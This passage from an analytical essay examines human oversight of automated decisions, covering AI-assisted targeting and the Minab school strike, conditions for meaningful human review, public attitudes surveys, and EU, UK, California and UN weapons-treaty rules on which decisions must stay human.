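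A missile strike on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The site was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the school from it for about a decade. An intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

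The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials involved told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. But Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

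Albergotti's sources blame the human analysts for the Minab school strike and think AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting so far establishes that an AI chose the school by itself. All three accounts can be true, in which case people had the final say and approved a target that a web search might have ruled out.

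Critics and defenders of AI targeting draw different lessons. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike does grave harm to civilians. The article in War on the Rocks argues that militaries cannot use AI at full speed under their present form of oversight, so they should redesign it. Commanders could use a second AI to argue against each proposed target, for instance by raising legal doubts or the risk to an alliance. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has reportedly found some anomalies. Such a check might well have saved the school. But staff who trusted Maven to catch old data could come to trust the second program in the same way.

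Another option is to slow down. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials think the systems mostly did what their makers intended, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up. The war was still going on in late November, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, a longer review of fixed sites would have done the United States little harm. A building that has stood in the same place for ten years will still be there tomorrow, so there is time to review it, unlike an incoming missile, which an anti-missile system has only seconds to stop.

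### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over the system. People blame this person because they were nearest to the failure, and that protects those who built the system or chose to use it.

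Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called the investigative work "sloppy". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it despite considerable opposition. The detective could have investigated more carefully, as Green accepts, but a department that gives its detectives a tool that is nearly always wrong can expect one of them to act on a false match eventually.

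Requiring a person to approve each decision seems to solve Sparrow's problem of killings for which nobody can answer, but it may put the blame on the wrong person. Simpson and Müller would blame whoever sends out an unready weapon, and an approval rule makes it easier for that person to blame the approver. "Humans, not AI, are to blame" has the same weakness as an explanation of Minab, because it doesn't identify which humans. It applies equally to the officials who cut the teams that protect civilians, none of whose members reviewed the site, and to whoever last looked at the target.

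It is fair to blame an approver if she could have made a different decision and had what she needed to see that she should have. Whether both were true depends on how her employer arranged the work.

### What makes review real

An approver needs enough time for each case. The best evidence for this comes from failures, such as Minab, where officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. That doesn't show how much time would have been enough, or that more time alone would have helped. An employer can still estimate how long a proper check takes and then limit the number of cases to fit. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved work this way, by giving fewer scans a second reader instead of asking radiologists to read faster.

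Time spent on review is wasted if the approver sees only what the machine saw. Reviewers who looked up Minab in the target database would have found it listed as a naval facility, however long they looked. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the bail judges who improved on their tool were the ones who acted on relevant circumstances. It also helps if the approver forms her own opinion first. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. But a judge who decides every case before reading the machine's draft saves no time, so the court gains a second opinion and should not expect a shorter queue.

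Approvers need the authority to refuse, because without it they can't stop anything. Policies mention this condition most often, but it is the least effective by itself. American judges have had full authority to reject risk scores and have often used it badly. Employers can also take the authority away in practice while leaving it on paper. Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the machine than to overrule it. Requiring a sentence of reasons for approvals as well would reduce that difference.

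Employers can count how often people override a machine, but the count means little by itself. European guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated, yet people should seldom override a machine that is seldom wrong. Suppose a machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. One reviewer overrides it 20 times and is right 15 times, which cuts the errors to 10, five she missed and five she introduced. Another overrides it 100 times and corrects all 20 errors, but also reverses 80 correct decisions, leaving four times as many errors as the machine made alone. The second reviewer looks more independent because she overrides the machine more often. Employers therefore have to find out how the overridden cases turned out and whom the overrides affected. Researchers needed records of both the scores and judges' departures from them to discover that judges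 were harsher to Black defendants than to others with the same score.

When the results of decisions are slow to appear or unclear, an employer can plant cases with known errors and see whether the reviewer stops them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. If a reviewer stops five of 50 planted errors, her employer knows she catches roughly one in ten, which was too few to justify the cost of review in an earlier example. Planted cases can reveal which reviewers are careless, but it is less certain that they make reviewers more careful with real decisions. The employer also needs a safe way to cancel any planted decision that a reviewer wrongly approves, especially an order for an air strike.

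### Giving each case to one decider

Meeting all these conditions can take as much work as having a person decide from the beginning. An alternative is to give some cases entirely to people and the rest entirely to the machine.

The evidence for dividing tasks between humans and AI is promising but thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI beforehand. These pairs did slightly better than either alone (+0.22), but with so few results that could easily be chance. In the 2026 review, pairs that divided the work also did better than those that did not, but the studies may have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause. Green's table is consistent with this approach, since it assigns the clearest cases to either humans or AI and requires evidence for any mixture.

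Dividing the cases between judges and a machine also makes responsibility clearer, because judges answer only for the judgments they wrote and the court service answers for the machine's. But somebody has to sort the cases, and a sorting error can send a hard case to the machine with no one checking its decision. Judges who hear only hard cases may get worse at deciding ordinary ones. A court could reduce both problems by also sending judges a random share of the routine cases, which would keep them in practice and show how the machine's decisions compare with theirs.

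If the judge with 1,000 drafts decided 100 of the cases herself, she would have 24 minutes for each instead of two and a half, and the machine would openly decide the other 900 for parties who had agreed to it. People who believe that only a person may send someone to prison would insist that every criminal case be among her 100. If there were 300 criminal cases that week, the court would need more judges or fewer prosecutions, even if she signed the machine's drafts for the other 200.

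## Do people object to the machine's errors or to the machine?

Some people want judges to decide every criminal case because they expect a program to make more mistakes. Others think no program should send anyone to prison, however few mistakes it makes. If most people object only to the mistakes, they would accept a good enough program, and the view that some decisions belong to humans has less popular support than it seems. Otherwise, improving the program will not end the dispute.

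### What polls can show

Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 74% of Americans said AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime, while 60% opposed giving it a role in deciding how to govern the country.

But people also object to machines making decisions that are not matters of life and death. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers five decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, and which patient has a medical procedure first. Fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make these decisions unsupervised. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved, so opposition to AI is not much weaker in lending than in parole.

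Patients are more relaxed about AI as long as a doctor can override it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, in which 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. For X-rays and other images, 53% were comfortable with AI reading them subject to a doctor's override, 52% with a doctor reading them with some help from AI, and 13% with AI reading them with no doctor involved. Patients apparently cared little whether the doctor or the machine led, but they wanted the doctor to have an override. The evidence on human review suggests that it often protects people less than they expect.

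A Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans to suppose that AI could read medical scans more accurately than people. According to Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study*, 81% would still want both AI and a human opinion, and only 3% would rely on AI alone. Many who chose both may still have been trying to avoid errors, on the assumption that two readers catch more than one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to a more accurate AI tends to make the result worse, but few members of the public would know this.

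### Bigman and Gray's experiments

To separate objections to a machine's errors from objections to the machine itself, researchers have to tell people how well it performs. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about a decision made by either a human or a computer and rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that decider to make it.

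| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A drone strike that misses its target and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants preferred the human even when the operation succeeded. But one success does not show how often a machine succeeds, so in the last study Bigman and Gray told participants how often each decider succeeded. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the child's surgery. The share was 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

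So most people gave up their objection when the machine was much better. The other 28% chose the doctor even though, according to the figures they had, 20 more children in every hundred would do badly. Unless they doubted the figures, they were giving a human decision a very high value in the formula for choosing between a person and a machine.

The result changed when each participant saw only the computer or only the doctor. They rated the computer with a 95% success rate at 2.63 and the doctor with a 75% rate at 2.94, although everyone had read that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. The computer's higher success rate mattered only when participants had to choose between the two. Patients seldom have that choice, so a hospital whose program outperformed its doctors might not persuade patients to use it unless it showed them both success rates together.

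Bigman and Gray thought people were averse to machines partly because machines seem unable to think or feel. This resembles the argument from dignity. But for the successful operation, the computer's apparent inability to think helped explain its lower rating, while its apparent inability to feel did not. Doubting that a machine can think is close to doubting its competence. A computer that described its emotions in an expressive voice did not get a significantly better rating than one with a flat voice. People may think better of today's language models than of the imaginary computers in a 2018 experiment.

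Later research found that people do not object to every moral decision by a machine. The paper *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes experiments in which people accepted a human nurse forcibly medicating a patient but not a robot nurse doing so, even when the circumstances and consequences were identical. But they accepted either nurse disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. The participants seem to have objected to a machine forcing something on a patient, but not to one protecting him. This fits the argument that dignity matters most where the person has no say.

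### Which jobs people would never automate

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation twice, once with AI as it was at the time and once imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper kind. For many jobs, then, people's resistance depends on how well they think the machine performs.

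Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits. Respondents considered 12% of occupations off-limits on these grounds. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the Market Design blog, lists some of the scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
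| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

This list does not separate life-and-death decisions from the rest, though it partly supports the common view, since people would keep judges human and let machines plan transport. According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article, respondents also found it repugnant to automate funeral directors and artists, who seldom make life-and-death decisions. They were ambivalent about automating nuclear reactor operators, whose mistakes could kill thousands of people. They mostly wanted to protect jobs in which one person cares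 for, judges or performs for another. The philosophical arguments for reserving decisions for humans apply to roughly the same kinds of work.

The 12% is weaker evidence for those arguments than it seems, because it is hard to say what a better priest or athlete would be. A robot could run 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but people watch sprinting to see what humans can do. Many churchgoers probably see a human priest as part of what they go to church for, so they may not have rejected a better service when they rejected the machine. Judges are a harder case, because a program could apply the law more accurately, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's test, and people could still think a judgment has to come from someone who is subject to the law.

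People would not automate the remaining 30% or so of occupations even with better AI, but they did not find automating them repugnant. Some respondents may have been thinking about unemployment, and others may not have believed that AI would become that good.

### Five reasons for objecting

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied particular uses of AI instead of whole jobs. They asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 of 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people rated each use. Participants also marked whether each use they rated was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

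| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Performing surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% | 49% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Hiring people without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 51% | 68% |
| Driving a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 28% | 38% |
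| Ranking patients in an emergency department | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |
| Detecting financial fraud | 5.60 | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Making employees' work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 15% | 37% |

Risk alone does not explain which uses people objected to most. Almost everyone considered both the driverless car and the robot surgeon risky, but people found the car much more acceptable, and far fewer thought it unnatural. People also objected more to automated hiring than to automated ranking of emergency patients, even though only the ranking is a life-and-death decision.

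The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. People who rate a use as unacceptable may tick every bad quality on the list, so Eriksson and colleagues also used a stricter method that gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities still predicted 46.6%. For uses by organisations, their formula was:

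**acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability**

Each quality's value is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For surgery with no doctor present, the formula gives 1.96, close to the actual 1.90. If nobody thought the robot risky, the result would be about 3.5, still below the neutral score of 4. If everybody also thought it beneficial, the result would be about 4.3, so even a robot surgeon that everyone considered safe and useful would be barely acceptable. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes differences between uses, not how opinion of one use changes over time. People might also stop thinking of robot surgery as unnatural once their friends had had it.

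### Applying moral rules and making moral choices

People are more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than choose one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments about companies that wanted to behave ethically, for example by avoiding forced labour. In the first four, either an AI or a human executive checked that the company kept to ethical standards. Participants were slightly keener to buy shoes from the company with the AI (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). In a similar experiment about a bank, the AI's advantage was larger, and participants suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they did the human executive.

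In the fifth experiment, participants rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying labour standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. So people thought the AI and the human about equally good at applying the rules, but clearly preferred the human for making them. Moor drew much the same distinction.

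These results may not apply to courts. Participants in the earlier experiments knew that the executives' pay or their company's profits could suffer if they were strict, whereas a judge earns the same whatever sentence she passes. People's suspicion of human motives may also not be the whole explanation. When Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics, the AI kept its small advantage, though the researchers had expected it to disappear. In a survey by YouGov (2026), 32% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones, a small difference in the same direction as in the fifth experiment.

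### How far to trust the answers

Most of these people had never faced the situations they were asked about. Riley warns in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* that people may be less comfortable with automation once it happens, because more will be at stake for them. He and Friis did not ask respondents about their own jobs.

Opinion could also move the other way as more people use AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it. The link was modest, though, and people who already liked AI may have used it more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults do not use chatbots, so many people have yet to form an opinion from experience. But using AI does not necessarily make people want it to make the decisions. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in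 November 2024 to 72%, and still fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on parole or a loan.

Most of this evidence is American. Bigman and Gray suggested that people in Japan might accept machine decisions more readily because they may be more used to robots, but they did not test this. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries. Its measure of principled opposition includes agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The paper acknowledges that the measure is less suited to finding out whether people would change their minds if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians.

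Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment that comes closer to answering the question. They plan to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better, fairer or cheaper an AI judge or weapon would have to be before they accepted it, and to check the answers with a donation task that gives people a reason to answer honestly. The smallest improvement that would lead people to accept the AI is roughly the value they place on having a human decide. The formula can't be used without this value, and nobody has measured it well.

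People can also be wrong about how well a machine performs. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon found that people's acceptance of AI ratings of moral character depends on how good they expect the ratings to be, and that feeling special distorts those expectations. Someone who feels special may sincerely say that she objects to the machine's errors, yet no record of accuracy would change her mind, because she believes she is an exception.

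### Why acceptance matters anyway

Even if everyone answered accurately, surveys would show what people accept, not what is right. Most white people in the American South probably trusted their county's all-white juries. Defendants also have more at stake than the average respondent, who will never stand trial, but pollsters seldom ask them.

The best reason to take public opinion seriously is that courts and hospitals work badly without trust. Bigman and Gray point out that even misplaced aversions affect behaviour and policy, as fear of vaccines does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women have breast cancer, and that radiologists catch 74% of cancers in the women they screen, while a program working alone catches 80%. If 80 of the 100 attend when radiologists read the scans, screening finds about 59 cancers. If ten of those 80 stay away because they distrust the program, it finds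 56. The more accurate program could therefore save fewer lives. This is a reason to introduce it in a way patients accept, perhaps with a radiologist still involved, and to keep asking whether they would now accept it alone.

Courts also depend on trust, because people who think a court is illegitimate have less reason to obey it or bring disputes to it. Vos expects litigants to accept machine rulings in small disputes, but a score of 2.64 out of 7 for AI judges in small claims and civil cases suggests that most Americans do not accept them yet. Almost none of the people who gave that score had ever dealt with an AI judge. A court could learn more by offering willing litigants a choice between a machine and a human judge, showing them the record of each, and counting how many chose the machine. The waits would have to be about equal, or the count might only measure how much people dislike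 waiting.

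## Where laws and treaties draw the line

A law based on any of these attitudes needs a test that officials can apply to particular cases. Some laws base the test on how seriously a decision affects a person. Others list uses of AI that need special care, or acts that only a human may perform. Diplomats discussing weapons have argued about what makes a weapon autonomous and how much control people must keep over it. Most of these tests mix the three views on which decisions people should keep, and all of them give odd results in some cases.

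### How seriously a decision affects someone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. The right applies in any field and is not limited to life-and-death decisions. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment with no human involvement.

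As an exception, an organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it and protects her interests. In the contract and consent cases, she can still ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result. The rule is therefore close to the first view in presuming that people should get a human decision, but it also allows for consent and appeal, which matter on the third view.

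The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank can have a clerk confirm whatever its program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it.

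SCHUFA only analysed the data and the bank chose the action, but the court was willing to call the analysis a decision if the bank's choice simply followed from it. By the same reasoning, a hospital program that estimates the 79-year-old's risk of dying in surgery might be making an automated decision if surgeons almost always follow its estimate, even though a surgeon signs every refusal.

The ruling also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. If one bank treats a low score as final and another treats it as one fact among several, the same woman's score is an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score.

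The bar for a significant effect can be low enough to include decisions that most people would readily leave to a machine. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the same court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data.

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally let a machine make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell the person, let her make representations and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if she asks. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Human involvement now mostly comes after the decision rather than before it, so the protection depends on people noticing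 that something is wrong and complaining, and Huq's doubts about appeals apply here too.

The Act is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, race or religion. A machine can make them alone only with the person's explicit consent or on a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. Data protection law would allow an employer to let a program dismiss a warehouse worker and offer a human review afterwards. But a program that renewed the same worker's blood pressure tablets would need his explicit consent or special legal authority, because it uses his health records. The stricter rule applies to the tablets even though losing the job would probably hurt him far more than a mistaken renewal that his doctor could correct the next day.

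### Listed uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists the uses of AI it classes as high-risk. They include helping judges research and interpret the facts and the law, ranking emergency calls or dispatching crews, triaging emergency patients, recruiting staff, and scoring credit.

The list resembles the common view but makes finer distinctions within fields. Software that removes names from published judgments is not high-risk, even though courts use it. The list does not include assigning parcels to vans, but it does include software that decides on dismissals or allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. The depot could therefore route its vans freely, but would need to take much more care if its program gave the worst routes to drivers it rated as slow.

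High-risk decisions can still be automated. The law mainly requires makers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the law requires a switch rather than a gate, because nobody has to approve each output.

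When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities, whose false matches can lead to detention, if it treats the requirement as disproportionate.

The Act's preamble adds that in courts "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This expresses the first view, but a preamble guides how judges read a law and creates no duty by itself. The binding rule closest to the first view bans using only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. The ban would apply even if the predictions were accurate.

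The second view has had less influence. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it does not require a comparison with the people they would assist or replace. An ambulance service that adopted a program like the one in the Swedish trial would have to document the program's accuracy and arrange for people to oversee it. The Act would not require a service to document the accuracy of unaided dispatchers, even though they did barely better than chance in that trial.

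These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Surgical robots would mostly fall under the later date.

Whether a use is on the list can also depend on who runs the system. Nowak, whose model ranks households for humanitarian aid, points out that the entry on public benefits covers systems used "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities". The model would be high-risk if a ministry used it to decide which families get help, but a charity's use of it on its own caseload would clearly be covered only if the charity was acting for an authority. Nowak intends to follow the high-risk rules anyway, but another charity need not, even though the harm to a family left out of the queue would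 be the same.

The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its deliberate exclusion of systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act treats a program that sorts job applications as high-risk, but it does not cover one that armed forces use only to rank buildings to bomb.

### Acts that only a human may perform

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Software may still offer them jobs, set their pay and rate them. But any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Companies must also review the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. They must protect the staff who do this from punishment for overruling the software, because staff who fear punishment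 might not use their authority to overrule it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it. A hard case would be a courier whose app ranks her slightly below her colleagues on every order, which halves her income. A human has to approve suspending her account for a day, which might cost her £80. The ranking costs her far more over a year but needs no human approval, unless a court accepts that thousands of small decisions add up to one of "equivalent" harm. She can ask for an explanation and a review, but she would first have to suspect that the app was ranking her lower.

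Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using software to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on the grounds that they are not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. Software can still sort and approve requests.

The California rule deliberately lets software approve requests but leaves refusals to people. This suits a field with a large volume of requests, because software can clear the easy approvals. It also resembles Nowak's principle that a machine may build a queue but may not reject anyone. The drawback is that an insurer's software can approve an operation the patient would be better off without, and no clinician at the insurer has to review it.

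The words "medically necessary" exclude some refusals that matter just as much to the patient. If the 79-year-old lived in California and his insurer thought his artery repair unnecessary, a clinician would have to make that decision. If the insurer refused to pay because his policy had lapsed, the rule would not apply and software could send the letter. People who sort decisions by their features would accept automating this refusal, because a lapsed policy is a matter of record with a clear standard. But records can be wrong, as Catherine Taylor's background check was, and the rule does not require a person to check them.

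Neither law makes an exception for software that performs better than people. A program that refused necessary treatment less often than doctors do would still be barred from refusing it. In this respect both laws put the first view into practice, but only for a few actions and mostly in fields its philosophical defenders seldom considered, such as parcel and meal delivery.

### Weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work and adopted a report in Geneva. The report contains elements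 that a future agreement might include, but the experts took no position on whether a treaty should follow.

The group first had to define a lethal autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair, a Dutch ambassador, explains the paragraph that defines it. The key words are "is capable of", so a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose.

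The chair also explained that if the people planning an attack pick out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, they have made the choice. If they only set a category, and the system finds and attacks whatever fits, the system still counts as autonomous. A missile sent against one column of tanks that a crew has found would therefore not count as autonomous, but a missile sent to destroy any tank in a valley would. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* had noted that an earlier draft also treated systems of the second kind as autonomous, even though people write the target profile and decide before launch how close a match must be.

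The Geneva definition implies a stricter idea of a human decision than the one that justifies a defibrillator. For a defibrillator, it seems to be enough that people chose in advance which heart rhythms to shock. Under the Geneva definition, the choice of a missile's target does not count as human just because people chose in advance which kinds of object to strike.

The definition appears to cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun's defensive purpose is irrelevant. It appears to exclude targeting software of the kind the United States used against Iran, because the software proposes targets and people order the strikes. This is strange, because such software can contribute to the bombing of a school, while the gun mostly destroys missiles.

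The report's requirements for these weapons changed in the last days before it was adopted. The table compares the draft with the adopted text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describe the draft, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted text.

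| Subject | Draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Required | Required |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Design and development of weapons | Mentioned | Removed |
| Law that applies | All relevant international law | Only the law of armed conflict |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch does not list such a requirement among the cuts. The closest provision it describes in the draft called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether the use of a weapon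 was lawful and ethical.

If the Post is right, the cut mattered because a duty to review each target would have put a person in the loop and could have covered software that only proposes targets. The text still requires human judgement and control, but governments disagree about what that means. Russia told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. Turkey said for the record that it does not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, or as adding to existing law. An army could set a weapon's limits in the morning, let it find and attack targets all day, and claim to comply.

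Existing law requires attackers to verify their targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object. Sari argues that because the duty concerns the actual target, nobody can fully meet it when switching on an autonomous weapon that hasn't yet found one. Either a person has to stay involved after that, or the machine has to carry out part of a legal duty. Sari's argument doesn't settle which, but it makes it hard to claim that a careful launch is all the law requires.

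The ICRC wanted to draw the line differently, according to what the weapon attacks. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, like the column in Sparrow's example. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but a weapon that learned to recognise it could strike it after it had gone back to carrying commuters.

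The first of these proposals follows the distinction between decisions about people and decisions about things. The second relies on a clear standard, because a tank remains a military object while a bus can change status from one trip to the next. The ban on targeting people was missing even from the draft. It would also have the odd result that a machine could sink a warship with 200 sailors aboard but could not shoot one sentry.

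In November, the treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. By September, 70 of the parties, a majority, supported negotiations, but the consensus rule lets a single state block any decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

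Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the result should be binding, so a treaty remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. For at least two more years, then, no treaty will specifically govern autonomous weapons, and armies will have to apply general rules that predate them.

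### Control of AI itself

All these rules concern what a machine may do to someone, but governments have also begun to call for human control of AI more broadly. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

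Burnham's call need not conflict with the 2025 Act, which lets British organisations automate more decisions. A country can let machines refuse loans and still require that people be able to switch those machines off. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi might have no brake, while a regulator could withdraw the fleet. Moor's one prohibition, on machines choosing our basic goals, is closer to what Burnham wants than any of the rules about individual decisions are. However, "control" can be as ambiguous in a compact as it is in the weapons talks.

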